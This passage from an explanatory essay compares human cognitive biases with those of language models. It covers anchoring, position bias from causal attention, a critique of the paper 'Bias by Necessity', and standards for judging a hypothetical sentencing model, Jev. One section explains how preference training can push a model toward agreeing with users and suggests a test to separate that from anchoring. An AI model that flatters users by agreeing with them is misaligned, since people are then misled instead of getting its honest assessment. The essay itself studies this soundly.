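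More persuasive evidence comes from experiments that pay people for accuracy. Pay reduces anchoring when people supply the anchor themselves, such as starting from water's usual boiling point to estimate its boiling point on Mount Everest. It has usually failed to do so when the experimenter supplies the anchor, as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Some psychologists concluded that two different processes were at work. The researchers fitted the model's number of adjustment steps, with and without pay, using only the anchors that people supplied themselves. For those anchors, pay raised the model's adjustment from 66% to 78% of the distance to the correct answer. With the same numbers of steps, the model's adjustment from the experimenters' anchors stayed at 44% with or without pay, because people knew so little about those quantities that extra steps barely brought the estimate closer.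 A companion study then found that, for both kinds of anchor, people adjust more when errors are penalized and less when taking time is penalized.

Other findings count against the effort explanation. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction away from an anchor. This is stronger evidence against the traditional account and the simplified example above than against the full model, in which an estimate can move back and forth. The psychologists Epley and Gilovich found that people adjusted less while memorising a string of eight letters, as the effort explanation predicts. But *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* reports that grogginess did not increase anchoring in people woken at night. The effort explanation would seem to predict an increase, though grogginess may not affect the mental resource that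 adjustment depends on.

Other explanations do not depend on saving effort. *Benefit of the doubt* notes that people use heuristics even when motivation, ability and effort are all high, and attributes this to the properties of neural systems. Korteling and colleagues similarly attribute anchoring, availability and some other biases to built-in brain mechanisms, such as association and lateral inhibition, which exaggerates differences in activity between nerve cells. This explanation is less exact than the cost model, since association could produce a bias of almost any size.

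The developer has a practical reason to care which explanation is right. If people anchor to save effort, a machine with ample computing power could lack that cause. If they anchor because a network of learned associations responds to the information it has just received, then a language model, which is also a network that learns associations, might have a similar problem however much computing power it gets. Korteling and colleagues make their claim only about biological networks, so whether it extends to language models is a hypothesis to test.

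### Can a cost excuse any error?

Critics can object that under a theory of this kind, no error could count against the claim that people are rational unless the researcher knows in advance how much effort thinking takes. Otherwise, the researcher can explain any answer by assuming that thinking took more effort if people stayed close to an anchor and less if they moved far from it.

The fit to the eight-letter experiment shows that this is a real danger. To match the results, the model's penalty for one adjustment had to be 4.58% of the penalty for error for people who were memorising letters and 0.003% for everyone else. Taken literally, remembering eight letters made the penalty for each adjustment about 1,500 times as large. The simplified example shows how such a figure can arise. Cutting the penalty a hundredfold added only 20 steps, so a modest difference in behaviour can correspond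 to an enormous difference in the penalty. In a simulation of another experiment, the fitted number of adjustments rose from 5 to 1,000 when people received incentives, and the model predicted a 42% fall in anchoring, but the actual fall was 8%.

Researchers can also choose what a model penalizes. It may be the use of time, attention, or nerve cells' energy, and *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes theories that penalize any departure from a default policy. With so many options, a determined researcher could probably account for most errors by choosing a suitable penalty.

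Lieder and Griffiths give much the same warning. They call revising assumptions about costs "a double-edged sword", because a researcher who invents limits carelessly could end up modelling irrational behaviour as rational. They want the limits measured independently, for example with tests of memory or processing speed. Where such measurements are missing, they want a model judged by how well it predicts results it was not built to explain. The finding about pay and the experimenters' anchors partly meets this demand, but the fit to the eight-letter experiment does not.

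People can also fall short of the theory's standard. In a planning task that Lieder and Griffiths describe, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time, and matched the optimal strategy about 55% of the time. In simple visual judgments, people gather more evidence than is worth the wait. But Lieder and Griffiths allow that careless beliefs about a subject such as astronomy can be resource-rational because they rarely affect important decisions, and that reasoning could excuse a great many mistakes.

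The seriousness of the objection depends on the theory's purpose, which Lieder and Griffiths describe inconsistently. In one passage they present it as a method for building models and deny that it is a new standard for judging people. Later they suggest redefining "cognitive bias" as a violation of resource rationality. Revising the costs is normal scientific practice if the theory is a method, since the next experiment can show that the revision was wrong. But it is a serious flaw if the theory is a standard, because a cost chosen to match someone's behaviour can't justify that behaviour.

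A developer can test whether a machine's bias comes from limited resources more easily than a psychologist can test this in people. She can often measure the time and hardware that an answer takes, and may be able to give the system more of both. If its anchoring then stayed the same, she would have good reason to doubt that the anchoring was a way to save time or computation. Whether standards should make any allowance for the time and hardware a machine needs is a separate question.

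### Sorting biases by cause

A single cause can produce biases with different names. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a model in which learners change their beliefs by sampling, and the sampling may stop too soon. When it does, the result is perseveration (sticking with the old answer) if the sampling started from the learner's last prediction, and anchoring if an experimenter set the starting point. Anchoring may also have more than one cause, so it is safer to ask whether a machine shares a cause than whether it shares a bias.

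| Proposed cause | Biases that may result | Could a machine lack the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited memory and computation | Stopping too close to a first guess; judging by what comes easily to mind | Yes, if storage and computation are cheap enough for the task |
| Limited communication | Reading an irrelevant number as a hint | Not when it has to work out what a user means |
| Motives and self-image | Hardening a cherished belief against evidence | Yes, if it has no comparable motive |
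| Statistics of past experience | Expecting tails after a run of heads | It lacks the human past but has its own training |
| Structure of the problem | Underrating options that began badly | Not if it chooses its own data as it learns |

Limits on communication apply to language models too, even though machines can easily copy data to one another. People cannot look into a speaker's mind, so they infer what the speaker means, partly by expecting the speaker to be relevant. A language model is in the same position with its user. If an experimenter asks whether a percentage is above or below 65, a listener may reasonably take 65 to be a plausible value, even when a wheel has picked the number, because the listener may think that nobody would ask the question if the answer were obvious. More computation would not remove the need for such inferences, but telling the system that the number is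 random should weaken their effect. In Jhang's test, Qwen3-8B followed the number almost completely even though it was labelled as random. If the model used the label at all, a reasonable reading of the prompt is a poor explanation for its answers.

Motives are harder to separate from limits. People sometimes hold a belief more strongly after seeing evidence against it, especially when the belief is central to their identity. Critics of resource-rational analysis cite this because saving effort might explain why people keep a belief, but not why they strengthen it. Yet Lieder and Griffiths include wishful thinking among the biases that limited resources could explain. If motives are the cause, a machine with no self-image to protect could lack those motives but might still repeat the resulting errors, because it learned from text by people who made them.

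Some apparent errors come from applying past experience to an unusual task. The psychologists Hahn and Warren explained the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails becomes more likely after a run of heads, in this way. It takes an average of 16 flips of a fair coin to get three heads followed by a tail, but 30 to get four heads in a row. People who see only short sequences are therefore more likely to come across the first pattern, even though heads and tails are equally likely after three heads. Korteling and colleagues suggest that people copy others and favour their own group because human ancestors lived in small groups. This explanation is harder to check because it depends on what those conditions were like. A machine has no such ancestors, but it learns from training data, which are a different kind of past experience.

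Some biases would affect any learner in the same situation. Griffiths points out that people must choose between exploring, which brings new information, and exploiting what they already know. Suppose the meals at a restaurant are equally likely to deserve a score of 3 or 7, so the true average is 5. Diners whose first meal is a 3 never return and keep believing the restaurant is a 3. Those whose first meal is a 7 keep coming back until their estimate settles near 5. The average estimate across all diners is then about 4, although nobody has forgotten anything or miscalculated. Diners could correct this by sharing their scores, but not by thinking faster. An AI system that learns by trial and error can acquire the same bias, while one that learns only from a fixed body of text does not choose its data in this way.

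## The limits and training pressures that machines have instead

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicts where a language model will go wrong from the problem the model developed to solve. It describes that problem using a scheme from the psychologist John Anderson, which covers a system's goal, environment and computational limits. For a language model, these are predicting the next token, the text it learns from and the network's architecture. Errors are likely when people use the model for something else, much as the human spine, which took shape in animals that walked on four legs, is prone to pain in people who walk on two. A model asked to do sums is still a text predictor, and its mistakes may reflect that. The paper leaves preference training for later work, but this is also a relevant pressure because it changes which answers a model tends to give.

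### A fixed number of steps for each token

Each layer of the network performs many computations in parallel, but a problem whose steps each depend on the previous result can require more sequential steps than the fixed number of layers in a forward pass allows. A model that has to answer such a problem immediately must then rely on whatever it has learned to associate with similar questions.

In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models puzzles in which two of up to 16 variables determine an outcome through a logical rule. The models had to find the pair from a list of trials. DeepSeek V3, an open model, did well on most rules when it could write out its reasoning. When it had to give only the answer, its accuracy soon fell to chance or to zero as the number of variables grew. The network was the same in both cases, so the difference came from whether it could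 write out its reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 16 tasks. The more tokens a reasoning model uses on a question, the less often models answer it correctly without a chain of thought, with a rank correlation of about −0.7 for the older model o3-mini. This correlation is weaker evidence about depth than the puzzle results, because a question can be hard for other reasons.

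Writing out the steps removes the limit but takes extra computation. In *Counting on Thinking* (2026), models recovered the ability to count by thinking first, but they needed more computation as the number of letters grew, and they had to repeat it on every trial. A person who counts the same kind of thing every day gets quicker, partly because the brain replays experience and turns practised operations into direct ones. A model doesn't get quicker in this way because its chain of thought leaves its weights unchanged.

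A model that answers in one pass can make errors that look like those of a person in a hurry. Someone given five seconds to multiply eight numbers does a few steps and guesses the rest, and the model may do something similar. But the person runs out of time, whereas the model is limited by how many steps it can perform in sequence, which a faster chip would not increase.

### Why the place of a sentence matters

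Information moves between tokens through attention. In each layer, the network gives every token a set of weights that add up to 1 and mixes in information from other tokens in those proportions. Standard language models apply a causal mask, which limits each token to information from itself and earlier tokens.

When each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, early tokens gain influence as layers are added. Suppose three tokens each spread their attention evenly over everything they can draw on. After one layer, the third token is an equal mix of all three. In the second layer it mixes them again, but the second token is now half first token, so the third token's mix becomes 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third. After a third layer, the first token's share is 79%. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a network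 made only of attention, with bounded weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text is about.

Real models do not collapse onto their first token, partly because residual connections add each layer's result to a token's existing representation instead of replacing it. If each of the three tokens keeps half of what it had and takes the other half from the even mixture, then after two layers the third token's representation comes 32% from the first token, 24% from the second and 44% from itself, so the middle token now contributes the least.

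Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and Claude used a document best when it was near the start or end of a long prompt, so performance followed a U-shape (recounted in Chowdhury, 2026, *Lost in the Middle at Birth*). Chowdhury measured how strongly each position in the input influences the last one in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights, and found a U-shape there too. In the trained version, the ratio between the highest and lowest influence was about 1,000, up from about 100. He calls the effect "a structural inevitability" in his conclusion, but elsewhere he says that training might overcome it and that influence, as he measures it, is not the same as accuracy in finding information.

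Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, estimated how much each layer of a trained model keeps and how much it mixes. They also accounted for positional encodings, the signals that mark each token's position, which tend to favour recent tokens. Over 30 combinations of models and texts, the average distance between predicted and measured influence fell from 0.62 under the attention-only theory to 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match. They leave open whether this pattern explains why models miss facts in the middle of a text. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) gives some reason to think it does. When a model had to look up one of 50 stored values, the bias in accuracy came largely from a matching bias in attention weights.

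Training data also affects which positions a model favours. Wu, Wang and colleagues trained small attention-only networks on data in which the answer was equally likely to appear at any position. Deeper networks favoured early positions more, as the theory predicts, but accuracy formed a U-shape only when answers in the training data were more likely to appear at both ends. Their networks lacked the residual connections that Chowdhury considers essential to the U-shape, so the two results do not conflict. An evaluator who finds a position effect in a full-sized model still can't tell from the curve how much of it comes from the architecture.

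### Does one-way attention make bias unavoidable?

*Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) argues that primacy (an advantage for early material), anchoring and sensitivity to order are mathematically unavoidable in any model with a causal mask. If so, such a model could not ignore an irrelevant number even if a developer told it to.

The paper defines a model as having a primacy bias if reversing the order of equivalent material changes the probability of some answer by at least a set amount. This definition does not require the model to favour early material, so a model that always favoured the last item would meet it. The paper defines a model as having an anchoring bias if its estimate rises, on average, when an irrelevant number rises.

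The proofs rest on a quantity called positional privilege. For position j it is

Φ(j) = Σ (over layers) Σ (over i ≥ j) A(i, j),

where A(i, j) is the average attention that position i gives to position j. With one layer, three tokens and even attention, the first has a privilege of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83, the second 0.83 and the third 0.33. A lemma states that privilege always falls from one position to the next.

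The lemma is false. The difference in privilege between an earlier position j and a later position k has two parts. The first is the attention that j receives from positions before k, which cannot be negative. The second, which the proof omits, is the attention that j receives from position k onwards minus what k receives from those same positions, and this can be negative. Suppose that in a single layer, positions 1 and 2 attend only to themselves and position 3 attends only to position 2. The privileges are then 1, 2 and 0, so the middle position has the most. Real attention weights are never exactly zero, but they can be close enough to zero to give the same order. The first position always has at least as much privilege as the last. Even this is little evidence of influence, because the model computes its next token from the last position, and attention among earlier positions matters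 only if its effects reach that position.

The first theorem assumes less than the lemma and proves less. It concludes that, for some input, changing the order changes some probability. The proof assumes that the output depends on position as well as content, which is nearly the conclusion. It also never establishes that the two orders mean the same thing. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would satisfy the theorem's conclusion, and a useful model has to treat them differently.

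The second theorem concerns anchoring. If the network attends to the anchor at all while processing the question, some information about the anchor enters its internal state, and *Bias by Necessity* infers that the answer must carry some of that information too. But later layers can cancel that information or leave it unused. Finding it in the answer would not be enough to show anchoring either, since an estimate that moved away from the anchor would carry as much information about it as one that moved closer.

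The effect size the paper suggests is impossible in the setting where it is tested. With 32 layers, an average attention of 0.05 and 2 nats of information per layer (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the minimum is 32 × 0.05 × 2 = 3.2 nats. An experiment with one low and one high anchor can convey at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because it can reveal only which of the two the model received. The paper calls its figure an order-of-magnitude estimate, but a minimum cannot exceed the maximum, and this one is more than four times as large. A third theorem concerns a remedy, averaging over orders, and the resources it requires.

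The experiments might still support the idea even if the proofs fail. Wu, Guo and Yiu tested 12 models on 20 estimation questions and varied the anchor's position within eight sentences of context. Anchoring was weaker when the anchor came later, and an exponential curve fitted the decline better (R² = 0.89) than a power law (0.81) or a straight line (0.74). But the exponential shape is an extra assumption. If attention is spread evenly, the theory yields a different falling curve, which they did not include in the comparison. The models, which they call frontier models, included GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. None is newer than 2024, so the results are a poor guide to current systems.

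Two experiments with people followed. In the first, 289 participants made eight estimates and saw the anchor either before or after some background information. Anchoring was stronger when the anchor came first. The average was 0.51 in that condition and 0.68 in the other, on an index that runs from the anchor towards the truth, so lower values mean more anchoring. The paper reports a difference of 0.52 standard deviations, which is within its predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55. However, its means and standard deviations imply a difference of about 0.79, and its test statistic implies about 0.76, both well above that range.

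The prediction also depends little on the language models. It multiplies a constant by 1 − e^(−βL), where β = 0.0127 comes from the models and L = 4 is the capacity of human working memory. That expression is only about 0.05, so the constant must be between 7 and 11 to give the predicted range, and Wu, Guo and Yiu set it from earlier studies of human anchoring. People who see the anchor first may interpret the background in light of it, and that explanation doesn't require a causal mask.

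In the second experiment, 175 people kept either two or six digits in mind while they made their estimates. The heavier load increased the advantage of early anchors. The effect of anchor position was also larger among people with low memory spans (0.61 standard deviations) than among those with high spans (0.24). Both findings are evidence that human memory limits contribute to the effect. The paper says that language models lack the human limit of about four items. If anything, this suggests that similar curves in people and machines have different causes.

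None of this gives the developer a reason to accept anchoring as unavoidable. The better theories of position show that text at either end of a prompt can start with an advantage. They may help explain why an irrelevant number has more effect in one place than in another, but not why it has any effect at all. If Jev has this kind of architecture, the developer could test how much of the effect depends on position by moving the line about the dice around the input.

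### A context window is not a working memory

The context window resembles human working memory in that each has a limited capacity and supplies the material for the task at hand. According to *Bias by Necessity*, both also take in material in sequence, give distant items less weight, and can favour what came first.

People can hold far less in working memory than a model can hold in its context window, so a task that strains a person may barely use the model's capacity. People keep about four chunks in mind, where a chunk may be a digit or a familiar phrase, while context windows have grown from thousands of tokens to millions. Holding six digits in mind noticeably burdened the people in the second experiment, but adding six digits to a prompt takes up almost none of the window.

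Models also fail differently from people. People forget items in a list or remember them wrongly, and they recall the early items better partly because they rehearse them and store them in long-term memory. Every token in a context window stays unchanged for as long as it remains there, so when a model overlooks a fact in the middle of a contract, the fact is still available to it. A useful human comparison would be someone skimming an open document.

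When a question follows a document, the causal mask prevents the question from affecting how the model processes the document. A human reader can reread the document with the question in mind, but a model can do something like this only by producing more text. For instance, it can copy the relevant passage into its chain of thought, where later tokens can draw on both the passage and the question.

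Hu and colleagues note that models may write long chains of thought because attention alone cannot keep many intermediate results in order. This suggests that a closer counterpart to working memory may be the amount a network can keep track of without writing it down, which a larger context window would not increase. An evaluator who wants to make an allowance for a machine's "limited memory" therefore has to say whether she means this limit or the size of the context window.

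### What next-token training leaves behind

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so decoding it is a mechanical procedure that is the same whether or not the hidden message is a likely sentence. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 nevertheless decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were probable sequences of words and only 13% when they were improbable. It also reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence, but only 53% of the time when it was not.

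How common a task was also affected GPT-4's performance. In ciphers that shift each letter along the alphabet, a shift of 13 places is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a remark that something had not been planned from the beginning when the shift was 13, but with a shift of 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but made errors when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

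Leaning towards common words is sensible for a system that predicts text. Suppose the letters of a garbled word are 10 times as likely under a rare reading as under a common one, but the common word is 50 times as frequent. By Bayes' rule, the common reading is then five times as likely. But working through a cipher leaves no such uncertainty, so a model that still leans towards the common word is making an error. This is roughly the opposite of the error in the engineers-and-lawyers experiment, where people gave too little weight to how common each profession was. A test made up only of known human biases could miss the model's error, which is McCoy and colleagues' main objection to judging these models by tests built for people.

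*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models on rare tasks, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It formed acronyms almost equally well from the first letters of words (100%) and the second letters (99.9%), but it used far more tokens on the rarer second-letter version, a difference that accuracy alone would not reveal. The model is two years old, so its results are weak evidence of what current models can do, but they show that training for reasoning need not erase the effects of earlier training.

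Word frequency only partly explains models' wrong answers. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) examined cases in which small open models gave a wrong answer although researchers could decode the right one from their internal states. The wrong answers leaned towards frequent words. Removing the part of the internal state associated with frequency moved the models towards rarer words, but it recovered the right answer in at most 5.4% of failures, because the right answer still lacked support of its own.

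Training a model to predict one token at a time can also teach it a shortcut. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes a task in which several paths lead outward from a central point and the model must write the path to a given end. During training the model sees the correct earlier steps, so it can get each later step right by looking up which point follows the last one. It never learns to choose the first step, which is the only hard one, so on new examples it picks a path at random. People who learned a route by following a guide might make a similar mistake, but the model's mistake comes from how the developers set up the training, not from a shortage of memory or time.

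### Copied errors and rewarded agreement

The text that models are trained on contains human errors. In next-token training, a model's expected penalty is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If people who have just mentioned a high number tend to give high estimates, a model that reproduces this link will predict the text better than one that ignores it. Training then favors the anchored answer, and more computation when the model answers won't necessarily remove it.

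Copying would explain why a machine with none of the human limits makes human errors, but it doesn't explain every resemblance. Numbers seen in passing should affect a model that had only copied human anchoring about as little as they affect people, yet the slot-machine sentences shifted the answers of all four models that Owusu and colleagues tested. Those shifts may have a more general cause, such as a learned tendency for any number in the context to make numbers close to it in value more likely.

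Preference training can push a model towards agreeing with users, because people may prefer answers that agree with them. Developers often fit a reward score r to raters' choices, so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). Suppose two answers are equally good except that A agrees with the user, and raters pick A 60% of the time. The gap in reward is then ln(0.6/0.4), or ln(1.5). Training raises the reward but also penalises departures from the earlier model. If that penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best compromise multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(ln(1.5)/0.1), which is about 58. A model that used to agree half the time would now agree in about 98% of such cases.

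These numbers are made up, and real training may stop well short of the best compromise. But they show how a mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in a model, even if no single rater was badly biased. McCoy and colleagues guessed in 2023 that next-token prediction shapes a model more than later training does, because it lasts much longer. The calculation is a reason not to judge a training stage's influence by its length alone.

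The habit could easily be mistaken for anchoring. A user who writes "I'd guess about 65%, but what do you think?" gives the model both a number and an opinion. If the model moves towards 65, it may be treating the guess as evidence, anchoring on the number or agreeing with the user. The developer can separate these explanations by extending Jhang's comparison of labels, presenting the same number as the user's belief, as a stranger's belief and as random. If the model moves towards the number only when it is presented as the user's belief, that would suggest agreement, and retraining on better comparisons would be more promising than extra thinking time.

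### Do models spend computation as a resource-rational agent would?

Reasoning models can vary how much they write, so they might economise on thinking, as people are thought to. Hu and colleagues think they do. Their puzzles allow two strategies. A solver can test one pair of variables at a time, which requires little record-keeping, or go through the trials and strike out the pairs each trial rules out, which requires a list of the remaining pairs.

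One study gave 3,000 puzzles to two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, and used another language model to classify their strategies. On 100 examples that people had labelled, the classifier was right 86% of the time. With few variables, the models mostly tested pairs. As the number of variables grew, they moved towards elimination. Under rules such as "exactly one of the two", where a single trial rules out fewer pairs, the DeepSeek models moved less and the Qwen models hardly at all. The length of DeepSeek R1's reasoning grew linearly with the number of variables, although the number of pairs grows much faster, from 6 for four variables to 120 for sixteen.

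The models evidently respond to the structure of the problem, but that alone does not make them resource-rational. Hu and colleagues didn't calculate the best balance between accuracy and resource use or measure the resources each strategy requires. Without those figures, they can call elimination rational where models use it and testing pairs rational where models don't, so the objection that resource estimates can be chosen to fit the behaviour applies in full. Their best statistical model also accounts for little of the variation in strategy (a pseudo-R² of 0.16).

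Another approach compares models with people. De Varda and colleagues reported that problems that take people longer also take reasoning models more tokens, and their claim drew several published replies. Later results are mixed. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found the relation in a task of choosing between explanations, even after controlling for item length, which alone correlated at 0.67 with human response times. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) extended the comparison to content moderation dilemmas. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used 50 invented words, found a positive relation for o4-mini but no general correspondence across models.

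Even a perfect correlation between model and human effort would leave open whether models are resource-rational, because a hard problem can take more steps even for someone who reasons inefficiently. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that changing the effort setting of two open models from OpenAI did not change how closely the effort they spent followed human effort. A more direct test of resource rationality is whether models stop thinking when the benefit of continuing no longer justifies the extra computation.

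The evidence is less favourable on that test. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) contrasts people, who may give up quickly on a problem when more work seems pointless, with models that carry on. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) asked each of seven reasoning models to divide one computation budget among several questions. If another thousand tokens would raise the chance of success from 10% to 12% on one question and from 50% to 80% on another of equal value, a sensible agent would use them on the second. The models failed to ration their budget this way. According to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), thinking accounts for a median of 94.7% of the spending on generated tokens, and higher effort settings often bring only small gains in accuracy.

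Training is a plausible reason. Developers reward reasoning models mainly for correct answers, and as Hu and colleagues point out, the models they tested had no explicit reward for saving computation. A person who thinks for too long loses time she could have used for something else, but when a model does so, the loss falls on whoever pays for the tokens. Nothing teaches the model to stop unless developers penalize token use during training.

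An evaluator therefore can't assume that saving computation justified a model's error. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* proposes testing this directly by randomly assigning different thinking budgets to the same kinds of problem and measuring how much accuracy each increase adds. If a slightly larger budget would have prevented the error, the computation saved doesn't justify it.

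## Choosing a standard for the job

Whether saved computation can justify an error depends on the standard. A patient who needs the right dose doesn't care how little computing the system used, but someone who needs an answer within eight seconds might. The coherence standard requires a system's beliefs and choices to fit together. The resource-relative standard requires it to reason as well as its time, memory and computation allow. The ecological standard requires it to be accurate in the setting where people use it, and the human-parity standard requires it to do no worse than people, or to make the same errors. An evaluator can reach a different verdict under each standard, as happens with Jev's dice effect.

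### Coherence and accuracy

An evaluator can test an AI system's coherence without knowing the right answers. She can ask for the probabilities of an event and its opposite and check that they add up to 1, or ask the same question in two wordings and compare the replies. For a forecast about next year, this may be the only test available today.

The usual argument for coherence is that incoherent probabilities can lead a forecaster to accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives event A a probability of 0.62 and its opposite 0.48, and will buy bets at those prices. Each bet returns 1 if it wins. He pays 1.10 for the pair and gets back 1, because exactly one of them wins, so he loses 0.10.

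A coherent forecaster can still be much less accurate than the incoherent one. If A happens, the incoherent forecaster's squared error on A is 0.38², or about 0.14. A second forecaster who gave A a probability of 0.20 and its opposite 0.80 loses nothing on such a pair of bets, but her squared error on A is 0.64. Counting errors on both claims, the incoherent forecaster is more accurate on average if events like A happen more than about 39% of the time.

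This is consistent with Joyce's proof that, for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better whatever happens. Probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43 would beat 0.62 and 0.48 whether or not A happened, but only by 0.005. The proof doesn't show that training a system to be coherent will produce such a forecast, and a developer who checks only for coherence may end up with the second forecaster.

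Tests of coherence also mislead when the two questions differ in meaning. In *Mind the Biases*, Lin and Ng (2023) had sentences about drug interactions reworded to sound softer, and a small language model's answers changed. They compare this with the framing effect. But in one of their examples, "requires" became "may require", which is a weaker claim, so a different answer need not be inconsistent.

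Logic and probability can also set different standards for which beliefs fit together. Suppose that if Tweety is a bird, then Tweety can fly. In classical logic, it follows that if Tweety is a bird and is one second old, then Tweety can fly. *Cognitive bias in large language models* uses this example to show why some psychologists read "if" as a claim about probability. On their reading the inference fails, because a bird can probably fly but a one-second-old bird probably can't. An evaluator who tests for "coherence" has to say which reading she is using.

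Jev gave its higher and lower sentences in separate runs, so they do not strictly contradict each other. A judge can still require that the same case get the same sentence regardless of any irrelevant line in the file. Jev fails that requirement, and the developer can show this without knowing the right sentence.

### As well as the machine allows

Taken literally, expected utility theory requires more than any real machine can do. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that a perfectly rational agent would choose the best action at every instant, but computing that choice takes time. They also consider systems that eventually reach the choice that was best when they started computing. A chess program of this kind may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to find the right move. A system could instead choose which computations are worth running, but that choice also takes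 time and is often harder than the original problem.

Their solution is to judge whole programs instead of single actions. Let L be the set of programs that a machine M can run, and let V(l, M, E) be the average utility that program l achieves on M over the environments E that it may meet, weighted by their probability. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L,

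which is the one with the highest average utility. Russell and Subramanian call this "a machine-dependent standard of rationality". The program does not have to reason logically, or contain a utility function. The utility function belongs to the designer, who uses it to define what the program is for.

To apply the definition, an evaluator needs a description of the machine, the probabilities of the situations it will meet and the value of each outcome. Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with a machine that sorts letters by reading handwritten postcodes. The machine jams if it is still processing one letter when the next arrives, so a slower machine can sort worse overall even if it reads postcodes more accurately.

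In one of their examples, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is known to be 8 seconds, the machine should run the slowest one. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the slowest procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The five-second procedure finishes half the time and has an expected value of 0.25. Using the five-second procedure is therefore the best policy under the uncertain deadline but a mistake under the known one, so an evaluator who saw only the answer could not tell whether to object.

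It is usually impossible to find the best program for a machine. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs. At least one of them would do best at tournament chess, but Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know which. An evaluator of a language model therefore has to settle for a weaker test of whether some other available program would do better on the same machine. Jev fails this test too, because a filter that deleted the line about the dice would take almost no computation and would stop the sentences from depending on a die.

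Bounded optimality also takes the machine as given, although somebody chose it. A hospital that installs a small, cheap model can't answer a patient's complaint by showing that the model did as well as its hardware allowed. An evaluator should excuse a machine's limits only if neither the developer nor the buyer could have removed them at reasonable expense. For example, the number of layers in a language model limits what it can work out in one pass, but that is a poor excuse when a user could have let it write out its reasoning.

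### Accuracy where the system is used

Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd, in *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* (1999), judge a way of reasoning by how well it suits its surroundings. One of their rules, take-the-best, can be used to decide which of two cities is larger. Someone using it compares the cities on the most reliable clue, such as whether each is a capital, then on the next most reliable, and stops at the first clue that separates them. In tests by Gigerenzer and Todd's group, such rules often predicted new cases about as well as statistical methods that used every clue, and sometimes better. Chater and Oaksford (2000) similarly start from what people believe and do in specific circumstances. They think most people are rational most of the time, and that failures are noticeable because they are exceptions.

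Ignoring information can help because lower variance can make up for some statistical bias. A simple rule with a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 1 has a lower mean squared error than a more flexible method with no bias and a variance of 9.

This advantage depends on the amount of data. If variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data and the simple rule's bias stays the same, doubling the data brings both errors to 4.5. With any more data, the unbiased method has the lower error. A shortcut that helps a person with a handful of examples may therefore hurt a system that learned from billions of words, but may help the same system when it has to adapt to a new user from three messages.

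The ecological standard needs more evidence than the others. The evaluator needs a representative sample of the cases the system will face, with the right answer to each. For prison sentences, there may be no right answers. Where outcomes exist, earlier decisions may have affected the records. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. A medical system that gives the right diagnosis in 99 cases out of 100 might miss every case of one rare disease. A rule that suits one environment can also fail when the environment changes. Real court files seldom mention dice, so Jev could do well on a representative sample of them even though it gives weight to dice rolls, which it should ignore. The developer would discover the weakness only if another irrelevant number in the files, such as a docket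 number, had the same effect.

### No worse than people

The human-parity standard suits a choice between a machine and a person. If a bank would otherwise employ a loan officer, it can reasonably ask whether the machine would do worse. The evaluator needs people's results on the same task and has to decide which people to use for the comparison.

Karanjai, Alsagheer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Rationality Between Large Language Models and Humans*, gave ChatGPT questions on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. ChatGPT scored 28%. A group of 300 people from Atlanta had scored 33.7%, and a group of people with master's degrees, recruited online, had scored 46%, so the model was about 6 or 18 points behind, depending on the comparison group. On base-rate questions it scored 50%, against 56% and 60%, which Karanjai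 and colleagues call comparable to human performance. But the base-rate question they print has only two options, and guessing on questions like that would also score about 50%. The model is long out of date, but anyone evaluating a current one would also have to choose a comparison group.

A model can be as accurate as each person it replaces and still do worse than those people do as a group. Suppose three doctors are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote among them is right 97.2% of the time. If three copies of a model are also each right 90% of the time but all fail on the same cases, their majority vote is still right only 90% of the time. An evaluator who compares one model with one doctor will miss this difference.

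Testing whether an AI system errs no more than people do is also different from testing whether it errs in the same way. The sentences Jev gave offenders moved about an eighth as much as people's did, so a court could say that Jev passes the first test. A psychologist who wanted Jev to predict how people sentence offenders would say that it fails the second.

### Two right answers to a card puzzle

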